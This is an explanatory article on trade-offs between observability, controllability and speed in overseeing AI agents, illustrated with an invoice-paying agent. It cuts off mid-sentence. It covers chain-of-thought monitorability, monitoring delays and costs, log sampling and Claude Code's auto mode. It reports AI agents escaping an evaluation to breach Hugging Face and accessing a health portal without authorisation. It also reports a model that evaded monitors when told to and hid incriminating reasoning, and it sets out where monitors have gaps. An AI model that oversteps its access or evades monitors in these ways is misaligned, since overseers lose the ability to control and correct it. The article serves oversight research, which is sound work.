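# Trade-offs between observability, controllability and speed in AI oversight

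## What observability, controllability and speed mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over several steps. A chatbot can only answer questions about an unpaid bill, whereas an agent can look up the order, check the bank details and send the money. Companies give such work to agents because it saves people time, but someone is still responsible for the result and needs to be able to see what the agent is doing and to change or stop it. Both kinds of oversight can slow the agent down, raise computing costs or limit what it can do, so anyone who deploys an agent has to decide how much of each is worthwhile.

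Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) complain in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people who call for oversight rarely specify what it should consist of. They define it as people monitoring the system and intervening when necessary.

### How an agent works

An agent runs in a cycle. A person makes a request, and a language model works out a plan, or at least a next step. The agent then takes an action, which is a step that reads or changes something outside itself, such as running a command or sending a payment. The model reads the result and picks the next action, and the cycle repeats until the model treats the task as finished or something stops it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of the evidence on agents, distinguishes the model from the harness and the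 environment. The harness is the software around the model. It determines which actions are available, passes results back, and may hold spending limits, logs and approval gates (points where the agent must wait for permission to act). The environment is whatever the agent acts on. Most of what an overseer can see or do goes through the harness, so two companies that run the same model can have very different oversight of it.

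A hypothetical company receives 200 supplier invoices a day and uses an agent to pay them. For each invoice, the agent reads the email, finds the purchase order, checks the delivery record, looks up the supplier's account and instructs the bank. That makes about a thousand actions a day, of which 800 only read something and 200 move money. A clerk in the accounts department is the agent's supervisor, the person who watches it and may intervene.

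According to Zhu and Cai, on each turn of the cycle a model must choose the right subgoal, put the right values into the action, notice when a result is incomplete or hostile, and stop for the right reason. An agent that fails at these in an accounts department could pay an invoice twice, get a digit wrong, accept a forged email about "our new bank details", or report that the day's work is complete when it has left the difficult invoices untouched.

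### The three quantities

Observability is how well an overseer can tell what a system is doing, and why, from what the system shows. For the clerk, this means seeing each payment's payee, amount and purchase order, the documents the agent read, and the agent's reason for any unusual choice. Zhu and Cai point out that a structured call to a bank's software names the operation and its details, so the bank can check and record them, whereas the same payment made by clicking through a website is harder to reconstruct. They also want evidence from outside the model, so the clerk should trust the bank statement over the agent's summary of what it paid.

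Controllability is how well an overseer can redirect, limit, stop or reverse what the system does. The clerk might correct an account number halfway through a job, cap the size of payments, halt the run, or recall money that has already been sent. Whether the clerk can recall money depends more on the bank than on the agent. A payment scheduled for the next day is easy to cancel, but the clerk may be unable to recover a completed transfer.

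Speed is the time from request to finished task, including all waiting. If the agent prepares a payment in forty seconds but the payment then sits until morning for a signature, the supplier waits overnight. Computing cost and the quality of the result are separate from speed, because a check that adds no delay can still be expensive to run or make the agent worse at its job.

### Where the words come from, and why the old tests do not fit

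Observability and controllability come from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. Kalman introduced them in 1960, according to a textbook chapter by Sarachik. In Kalman's wording, quoted by Gilbert (1963), a system is controllable if some input can take it from any state to any other state in a finite time. A system is observable if someone can work out its internal state from a record of its outputs.

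Kalman's *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) gives exact tests of controllability and observability for linear systems with known equations. Such a system has the form dx/dt = Fx + Gu and y = Hx, where x is a list of n numbers describing the internal state, u is the input, y is the output, and F, G and H are fixed matrices. Placing the matrices G, FG, F²G and so on up to Fⁿ⁻¹G side by side gives a larger matrix whose rank (the number of independent columns) is the number of state variables that the input can steer. The system is completely controllable when that rank is n. The same calculation with the transposes of F and H in place of F and G gives the number of state variables that can be worked out from the output. An engineer who knows F, G and H can therefore calculate both properties before the system runs.

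Nobody can write down F, G and H for an invoice agent. Mathematicians have extended the observability test to nonlinear systems, but Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) explain in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* that the extension assumes a smoothness that language models lack. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *When control meets large language models*. They connect the formal analysis of controllability and observability with structured state-space models, a family of designs built on equations much like Kalman's. For language models in general, they describe looser methods of steering from outside, such as searching for better prompts or editing the model's parameters.

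Liu and colleagues prove a positive result about observability. If a model runs deterministically, an observer who sees all the text it works from can determine its internal state, except for differences that do not affect what the model would write next. The result fails when there is a hidden system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's request), because several internal histories can then produce the same visible words. Even without a hidden prompt, the result is of limited help to a clerk, because text that determines the state in principle may still not show her the agent's reasons.

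Sampling is a partial substitute for controllability. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as a black box, runs it many times with random inputs and records which outcomes appear. If an outcome can only be safe or unsafe, the paper's formula shows that 368 runs from one starting prompt are enough for 95% confidence of having seen every outcome that occurs at least 1% of the time. This is weak assurance for the invoice agent, because the sample could miss an error that affects one invoice in 150, which would still occur more than once a day. The guarantee also no longer holds if the inputs, the starting prompts or the way of measuring the outcome change.

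Cheng and colleagues applied the method to three small language models, asking for stories at a chosen level of formality from 0 to 1 and giving feedback over five turns. None of the models could cover the whole scale without examples in the prompt, but two could with five examples. In a separate comparison of models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, coverage improved with size, but the largest model still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random output. The models behind commercial agents are far larger, so these figures are poor evidence about them, though decent evidence that controllability should be measured rather than assumed. Even a perfect measurement of the model would not cover the systems the agent acts on, such as the bank and the mailbox.

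Researchers who study how people work with automation use the same ideas in a form that suits agents better. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, call for observability, meaning that users can see what an automated agent is doing and what it will do next, and "directability", meaning that they can redirect it fluently when they recognise a need to. Observability in this sense is a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property, and it depends on the user. The same agent can be more observable to a programmer than to a clerk if only the programmer understands its display.

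This literature also has a name for the clerk's job, supervisory control, in which a person gives a computer instructions and receives information from it from time to time, while the computer handles the process continuously. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. The clerk does only part of this work while the agent is running. She decides which invoices the agent may handle and writes its instructions, watches the payments, finds out why one bounced, halts the run if she must, and rewrites the instructions the following week.

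### Seeing without stopping, and stopping without seeing

Observability and controllability are separate aspects of oversight, and more of one does not necessarily bring more of the other. Kalman's paper illustrates this with an electrical circuit containing a coil and a capacitor, in which the input is a voltage and the output is the current. The voltage can change the sum of two internal quantities (the magnetic flux in the coil and the charge on the capacitor), but that sum does not affect the current. The current does depend on the difference between the two quantities, which the voltage cannot change.

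The overseer of an AI agent can also have observability without controllability, or the reverse. Suppose the invoice agent works at night, pays by instant transfer and logs every document it reads and every payment it makes. At nine in the morning, the clerk opens the log and finds that the agent sent twelve payments to a forged account, the first at 2.14 a.m. She has nearly perfect observability but no control over last night's payments. Suppose instead that she has a button that halts the agent within a second and a screen that displays only "Running: 87 invoices processed". She can stop the agent, but the screen would look the same if it had paid half of the 87 to the wrong people, so she has no basis for deciding when to press the button.

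Gaube and colleagues say that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have the causal influence to carry it out. Zhu and Cai warn against taking an available takeover button as proof of effective control. A button that doesn't give effective control is worse than a gap in the equipment, because the clerk who has it is responsible for payments she had no practical chance of preventing.

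### Where a person can stand

A supervisor can act before the agent starts, at each action, while the agent runs, or after it has finished.

Acting beforehand means setting limits. The clerk might let the agent pay only suppliers on an approved list, cap payments at 5,000 euros, and require it to refer any change of bank details to her. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that agents need much more of this than earlier systems did, and that the limits should specify when the agent must hand a decision back to a person.

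With a human in the loop, the agent waits for a person's approval before it acts. Baum and colleagues object that reviewing every action defeats the purpose of delegating, and the invoice case supports them. At two minutes an invoice, 200 approvals take six hours and forty minutes, which is most of the working day that the agent was supposed to free. People also tend to give each request less attention as requests pile up. The objection is weaker when only selected actions need approval. If the agent has to stop only for changed bank details, the clerk may get three requests a day.

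A human on the loop watches the agent work and can interrupt it, so the agent loses time only if she does. This works when a person can notice harm and react before it builds up, so it suits a batch of payments that the bank will release at five o'clock better than instant transfers. It also requires steady attention over long uneventful stretches. Baum and colleagues, following the research on automation, consider this the hardest part of a supervisor's job to do well.

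In an audit, the clerk or someone senior to her reads the records after the run, corrects any errors that can still be fixed and adjusts the limits for the next run. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this slower work from real-time oversight. Developers may look at patterns over days or weeks and retrain the system, and compliance officers may check it against regulations and contracts. Audits don't delay the agent, but they can prevent only later errors.

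A company can combine these positions. For example, it can use the 5,000-euro cap to decide which invoices go to a gate, and use the audit to find out whether the cap is in the wrong place. The right combination depends partly on the agent's autonomy, meaning how much it decides and does without a person. Baum and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds for shifting effort towards the beginning and end of a run, but they don't measure how many errors each position catches.

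### What oversight costs

The most visible drawback of requiring approval is delay. An agent that reaches an approval gate at 6 p.m. may sit idle until the clerk arrives the next morning, and by then any supplier discount for same-day payment will have expired.

Computation is easier to overlook. A company can have a monitor, a program that is often another AI model, read what the agent writes or does and flag anything suspicious. The monitor has to process a lot of text. If it runs alongside the agent, the payments go out as quickly as before, and the cost appears only on the computing bill.

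The remaining drawback is lost capability. An agent that may pay only suppliers on the approved list cannot pay a new plumber on the day a pipe bursts. A model can also solve fewer problems if its developers require it to reason in a way that people can follow. Lost capability is the hardest drawback to measure, because the company has to compare the agent with a less restricted one that it never ran.

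Some oversight makes up part of the time it takes by preventing mistakes. Suppose the agent misreads a supplier's account number in a scanned letter, and that supplier has twelve invoices due for payment that day. Checking the first payment to any new account number takes the clerk a minute, while the agent waits. Without that check, the agent sends twelve payments to the wrong account, and the clerk spends the afternoon on the phone to the bank.

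## What readable reasoning costs in performance

Before an agent acts, its model usually writes out some reasoning, called its chain of thought. The invoice agent might write that the supplier's email gives a new account number, that the supplier record still has the old one, that the email asks for payment today, and that it will therefore pay the new account. This text shows, before the money moves, that the agent is relying on an unverified email, while the bank statement would show only a payment to an unfamiliar account.

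*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company can use a monitor to read a model's written reasoning along with other relevant information. The company can then block a suspicious action, replace it with a safer one or examine the case more closely. When models misbehave, their reasoning often shows it in plain words, as in one of the paper's examples: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

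### Why there is anything to read

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers to produce each one. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through the text written so far. A calculation with too many consecutive steps for one pass through the stack therefore has to go through that text, which Korbak and colleagues compare to working memory. Because models learn from human writing, they tend to use words in their ordinary sense.

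This argument applies only to hard tasks. On an easy task, the model may write out reasoning it doesn't need, and the text can omit whatever determined its answer. Some harmful actions, such as paying a forged invoice, take very little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think the most severe risks probably do require extended reasoning, but they treat this as an open question.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a model's relevant behaviour from what it can read. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, split it into two parts that another AI model can score. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. For example, "Details checked, paying now" is legible but has almost no coverage, while a page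 of private abbreviations might have full coverage but be useless to a person reading it. Emmons and colleagues found high monitorability in several leading models on difficult problems, but they warn that such scores are of little use for judging a model that is trying to avoid detection.

Keeping a model's reasoning readable can make the model slower, more expensive or less accurate. Every token takes computing time, so a developer who wants a quicker agent has a reason to train it to write less. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward intelligible text, and Korbak and colleagues warn that a lot more of it could pull the text away from ordinary language. To keep the reasoning readable, the developer could release an earlier version of the model, from before the text deteriorated, or reject a new design that reasons without text, but either choice may mean a less capable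 product. The capability, computation or time that the developer gives up can be called the monitorability tax.

A model rewarded for reasoning that looks sensible may learn to write text that no longer reflects how it reaches its decisions, which makes such rewards a risky way to avoid the performance loss from readable reasoning. For a similar reason, Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend showing the chain of thought to users, because developers would come under pressure to make it look safe. They also concede that some direct training of the reasoning might make models behave better, a benefit developers would lose if they ruled out such training to protect monitoring.

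### What shorter reasoning loses

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between length and monitorability. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, whose parameters OpenAI has published, to reach correct answers with less text. Another AI model then scored each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for coverage and for legibility. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two scores (the square root of their product), so a zero on either makes it zero.

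On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the average chain shrank by two-thirds, from about 71 sentences to 24, while the monitorability score fell by about 8%, from 3.79 to 3.48. But an average score doesn't show which sentences were lost. The invoice agent could drop the sentence about the new account number, which is the only one the clerk's monitor needs.

Anwar and colleagues then tried to recover the loss with a further round of training. For each question, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for a chain z and its output o, given the question x, is

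r = (1/L) × [log p(o | x, z) − log p̄(o | x)]

where L is the length of the output, p(o | x, z) is the probability of that output after that chain, and p̄(o | x) is the average probability of the same output across all the chains sampled for the question. Suppose the output is the single word "pay". If its probability is 0.9 after its own chain and 0.45 on average, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If "pay" has a probability of 0.9 after every chain, the reward is zero, because reading this particular chain tells a monitor nothing extra about the decision.

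The training concentrates on the least informative three-quarters of the chains. It also penalises the model for changing the output that follows from a given chain, which discourages it from turning ordinary words into a private code. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn what would satisfy a particular one.

| Test | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Share of loss recovered | Share of token savings kept |
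|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On the science questions, giving up about a fifth of the token savings recovers a little over half of the lost monitorability. The trade-off is much worse on the mathematics problems, where giving up more than a quarter of the savings recovers less than a quarter of the loss. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME held steady or improved, so here the added monitorability requires more computation but does not reduce capability.

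The same training can also make a model easier to monitor when its reasoning has not been shortened. Anwar and colleagues applied it to a smaller model and asked two monitors to predict, from part of the reasoning, whether the finished response would be safe. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, one monitor's balanced accuracy (where guessing gives 50%) rose from 60.5% to 70.2%, and the other's from 63.8% to 74.6%. These are useful gains, but a monitor that is right three times in four is too unreliable to use alone when the stakes are high. Easier monitoring can also require much longer reasoning. On a test of ethical judgment, another model's average chain grew from 33 sentences to 61.

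Readable text can also have little effect on the model's answer. Anwar and colleagues searched for passages that clearly changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than ten percentage points. In the unshortened GPT-OSS-120B, only 42% of reasoning chains on GPQA-Diamond contained one. The other chains may still help a monitor predict the answer.

Length is only a rough guide to monitorability. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares an ordinary model, Gemma, with a version that drafts and refines whole blocks of text instead of writing strictly one token at a time. The block-writing version wrote less reasoning on every monitorability test, all taken from Guan and colleagues (2025), but its monitorability was similar. This is a little surprising, since earlier work had found that longer chains of thought are generally more monitorable. The paper's possible explanation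 is that the model still worked through its blocks in order, so much of its reasoning may have passed through text in the usual way.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found a weak and inconsistent relationship between capability and monitorability, so developers can't count on better models being easier to monitor. In one small model, the two rose together in mathematics but often moved in opposite directions in other domains. In another, they moved in opposite directions in mathematics and rose together in programming. Training one of the models to follow instructions made it highly monitorable but substantially worse at its tasks. How much readable reasoning reduces performance, and perhaps whether it does at all, seems to depend on the model and the task.

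### Training a model to be easy to check

An older experiment measured how much accuracy is lost when solutions are made readable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's summary, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

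The researchers then trained two models against each other. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a verifier built with about a thousandth of the computation judged them. In each round, the researchers first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. They added the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training for the next round, so a trick that had worked once was less likely to work again. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejecting every incorrect one, however persuasive.

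In the end, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the starting model's, and the solutions were correct much more often. But correctness improved only half as much as it had when the model was trained on correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained on correct answers alone. A company that made the same trade-off with its invoice agent would double the error rate to make errors easier to find.

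There are good reasons not to assume the same trade-off for an agent. The problems were simple, each had a known correct answer, and the models are now old. The result also depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, and when it was ten thousand times smaller, training became unstable. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. The lasting finding is that training a model to write text a small model can check also made the text easier to check for people with little time, although the training used no human judgments of legibility.

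Kirchner and colleagues suggested keeping the model's working separate from the proof it presents, and Kim and Lee have since built a system along these lines. One model, the solver, is trained only to get correct answers. A second, the translator, rewrites each solution in a form that a verifier can check, while keeping the solver's answer. On a test of 1,024 mathematics problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the older method, run with the same small models, scored 22.3%. They acknowledge that this comparison may be unfair to the older method, because the prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. They didn't test legibility on people, and observed only that the translated solutions generally became shorter and better structured.

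Translated solutions, if they do turn out to be easier to read, help an overseer check whether an answer is right, whereas a chain of thought may reveal how the model reached it. Checking the answer is usually enough for a mathematics problem. The invoice clerk often needs to know how the agent reached its decision, because a translator could write a tidy justification for a payment that the agent made on the instructions of a forged email. The translator also has to process every solution, and this extra computation partly offsets the benefit of preserving accuracy.

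### Reasoning without text

All of this assumes that the model has to write its reasoning down, which some newer designs do not require. When an ordinary model writes a token, it reduces a large set of internal numbers to one choice from a fixed vocabulary. A latent-reasoning model can instead feed those numbers back into its own layers and continue the calculation without choosing a word, so it can take more consecutive steps between pieces of text. Korbak and colleagues point out that such a model might not need to put any of its reasoning into words, which would leave a text-reading monitor with no reasoning to check. They suggest looking for hybrid designs that do some of the reasoning internally and keep some of it visible.

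Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI used "looped transformers" in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September. A looped transformer runs its internal numbers through the same layers several times, so more of the calculation can happen before any text appears. The safety experts in Fortune's report were alarmed less by Astra itself than by the prospect that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

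OpenAI reports that in simulations based on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well agents use a computer, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. The two models differ in much more than architecture, so the 35-minute gap does not measure how much keeping reasoning in text slows a model down. Still, a customer choosing between them will notice the time saved on the first day, while a loss of monitorability may not matter to the customer until something goes wrong.

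### Making the model itself readable

Another approach is to make the model's internal calculation easier to understand, so that oversight doesn't depend on what the model writes. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. A model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the others. In an ordinary, dense model, almost all weights are non-zero, so each part is connected to nearly every other. Gao and colleagues trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero.

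Researchers gave sparse and dense language models 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed every part of the network that the model could do without and called what remained a circuit. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks needed only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another detects which kind it is, and a later step copies that information to the end of the text.

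A circuit can also reveal errors that nobody has seen. One model calculated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. A correct prediction like this is better evidence that researchers understand a model than a plausible explanation from the model itself.

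Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. If the invoice company now pays 10 euros a day to run its agent, a sparse equivalent would cost 1,000 to 10,000 euros a day. Gao and colleagues also spent about a day interpreting each of the three circuits they studied closely. They see room for improvement, and larger sparse models did offer a better combination of capability and interpretability. But they had not found a way to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they doubt that sparse models will ever be as efficient as dense ones.

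Researchers hope to use small sparse models to learn what to look for in large dense ones, or to build a sparse counterpart that covers only one important kind of behaviour, such as deception. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports the idea that sparse models are useful to study. It reports that a substantial fraction of their non-zero weights can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. This work has not yet produced a readable agent that companies can buy.

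Some parts of the job, though, don't need a language model. An ordinary program can compare an account number with the supplier record. Anyone can read its rule, and it is at least as accurate as an agent and costs almost nothing to run. Requiring readable reasoning reduces performance more when a task has no short rule, such as working out from a badly scanned letter which of two deliveries a supplier is charging for. A company can therefore reduce the performance loss by giving the agent only the work that requires one.

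### Monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

Korbak and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, recommended that developers publish monitorability results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In OpenAI's tests, it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to.

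The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release, which describes the decrease as "substantial" and reports lower monitorability "across most output token lengths". Something besides brevity is probably involved, because if Astra were harder to monitor only because it wrote less, comparing outputs of similar length should remove most of the difference. OpenAI's published account does not establish how much the looped design contributes.

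OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, with roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks. A better-behaved model needs less watching, but this result is not independent of the loss of readability, because an overseer who can see less of a model's reasoning has weaker grounds for believing that it behaves well. In a later revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider the results together with the limits of its monitoring. For now the company relies on more monitoring of a less readable model, and checks every external use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost".

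## What automated monitoring costs in delay and computation

A monitor can check an agent's action before or after it takes effect. In synchronous monitoring, the agent waits for each check, which lengthens the task but prevents any harmful action that the monitor detects. In asynchronous monitoring, the agent keeps working while the monitor checks its actions as they happen or later. This doesn't lengthen the task, but some harm may occur before anyone can stop it. Both methods use the same amount of computation if the same monitor processes the same text.

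If a synchronous check takes two seconds, checking all of the invoice agent's thousand daily actions adds 33 minutes of delay a day. Checking only the 200 payments adds less than seven. Neither delay matters much to a company whose agent works through the night, but a person waiting at a screen for an answer that takes forty actions would notice an extra 80 seconds.

### How much harm a late alarm allows

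For asynchronous monitoring, the harm done before the agent stops is roughly

harm = r × (d + s)

where r is the rate of harm, d is the detection delay (from the start of the harm to the alarm) and s is the stopping time (from the alarm to the halt). Suppose the agent has accepted a forged account number and sends 2,000 euros there every five minutes, or 400 euros a minute on average. If the monitor raises an alarm after 15 minutes and the clerk halts the agent three minutes later, the company loses about 7,200 euros.

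The formula works only when harm builds up steadily, which is often untrue of payments. A late alarm does no harm if the clerk can still cancel the batch before the bank releases it. The harm from an instant transfer happens all at once, so an alarm ten seconds later may be no more useful than one the next morning. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages among the irreversible actions that most need real-time checks. It recommends layered checks before actions, during them and across several steps. The invoice company could therefore let the agent read and prepare payments under asynchronous monitoring, and make it wait only before an instant transfer.

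Stopping an AI agent can take much longer than detecting a problem. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run reached a public chatbot from an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, the monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. Instant detection would have shortened that time by only about a tenth. OpenAI later revised its intervention procedures.

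In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that checks whether a research job still has permission each time the job requests output from a model. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that it cuts a job off within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction to stop. The delay comes from caching (reusing a recent answer instead of checking again), which helps the service handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. The 35 seconds exclude the time before a monitor or a person decides to stop the job, including any time people spend working out whether an alarm is real.

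### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI expanded its internal monitoring after an incident in July 2026, when its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that starts with detectors that need little computation and passes possible problems to automated investigators that need more. The investigators examine an agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events.

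OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent could therefore keep running for an hour after the system detects a problem, even if OpenAI met both targets. At the invoice agent's 400 euros a minute, that hour would cost 24,000 euros.

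The timing is slightly different when OpenAI's own staff use Codex, its programming agent. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use at the end of each turn, and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Because a single turn can be long, OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. Both 30-minute figures are targets, one for issuing an alert and the other for the gap between checks, not measured average delays.

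A monitor also needs to see enough of a model's sequence of steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that each step can look acceptable while the steps together produce something the user would never have approved. For one long-running model, OpenAI built a monitor that reads the whole sequence and can pause the session. The user then examines what happened and can resume the work if the alarm was false.

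Reading whole sequences takes a lot of computation if the monitor starts from the beginning after each action. If processing an invoice takes five actions and each adds a page of text, the monitor reads 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 pages instead of five. Over a thousand actions, it reads 500,500 pages instead of 1,000. A company can avoid much of this work by reusing earlier computation or by checking less often, but checking less often delays detection.

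Coverage matters even more than speed. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI* says that the Hugging Face incident began in evaluations where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour. The monitoring now covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs (reward-based training of its most advanced models) and evaluations, as well as internal use of Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

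When OpenAI replayed the recorded July incident with the new monitors running, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours later. This is encouraging, but Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also strengthened the system after learning what had gone wrong, so the replay is a weaker test than a new kind of incident would be.

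OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computation models use to produce output) being monitored, though the share varies a lot between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company won't pass the cost on to customers and didn't say how much of its total computation it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the total cost. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost up to about as much as running the agent, which is well above OpenAI's estimate.

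### What sampling the logs loses

An asynchronous monitor can read only what the company has recorded. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. If the bank logs every model call, reasoning step and tool use, storing and processing the records becomes impractically expensive. Other companies also hold some of the records and don't share them.

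The bank could record a random sample instead. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where companies may log one packet of data in every thousand. If a company records each action with probability p, its chance of recording at least one of k harmful actions is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If the invoice agent sends twelve payments to a forged account, the company has about a 1% chance of recording any of them when it samples one action in a thousand. Sampling one in twenty raises the chance to 46%, but for a single forged payment it would be only 5%.

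Sampling is much better for estimating how common a problem is than for finding individual cases. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI takes a random 5% of the activity cleared by the detectors that use the least computation and sends it to the next stage of review. If reviewers found three real problems in that sample, OpenAI could estimate that the detectors had missed about sixty, though the estimate would be rough with so few cases. The company could then judge whether its detectors need work, but most of the sixty problems would remain undiscovered.

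Sampling individual actions also breaks up the sequence an investigator needs. The log might contain a payment to a new account but not the email that led the agent to make it. The company would do better to keep the complete record of every payment, including the documents behind it, and sample only routine searches that led to no payment. This follows Srikumar and Nguyen's advice to choose a useful level of detail and monitor high-stakes work more heavily.

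Companies must also decide how long to keep the logs, and it's easy to delete them too soon to save on storage. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, in a review of its models' activity, Mediafax reports. A company that deleted its records after a month would have had no records of the incident left to review. Longer storage costs more and exposes more private information, which is why Srikumar and Nguyen want rules on access and retention from the start.

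### Claude Code's auto mode

A synchronous monitor has to be quick and accurate enough that people don't switch it off. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before running commands or changing files. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a monitor makes these decisions (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). By 12 November, auto mode had become the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

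Many actions are exempt from checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can use tools that don't change anything, such as file reading and search, without waiting. It can also edit files inside the user's project, because version control (software that keeps earlier versions) lets the user review the changes later. Users can exempt more actions with narrow rules, such as one for a program that tidies code layout. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any command, because they would exempt the commands that could do the most damage.

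The monitor checks everything else, including system commands, web requests and changes outside the project. In the first, fast check, a language model reads the proposed action and answers "block" or "allow" in a single token. Anthropic instructs it to err on the side of blocking. The action goes ahead if the answer is "allow". Otherwise, the model runs a slower check, reading the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully before it decides. Only the final instruction differs, so the slow check can reuse nearly all the computation from the first reading. If the slow check also blocks the action, the agent has to look for a safer approach.

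Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions:

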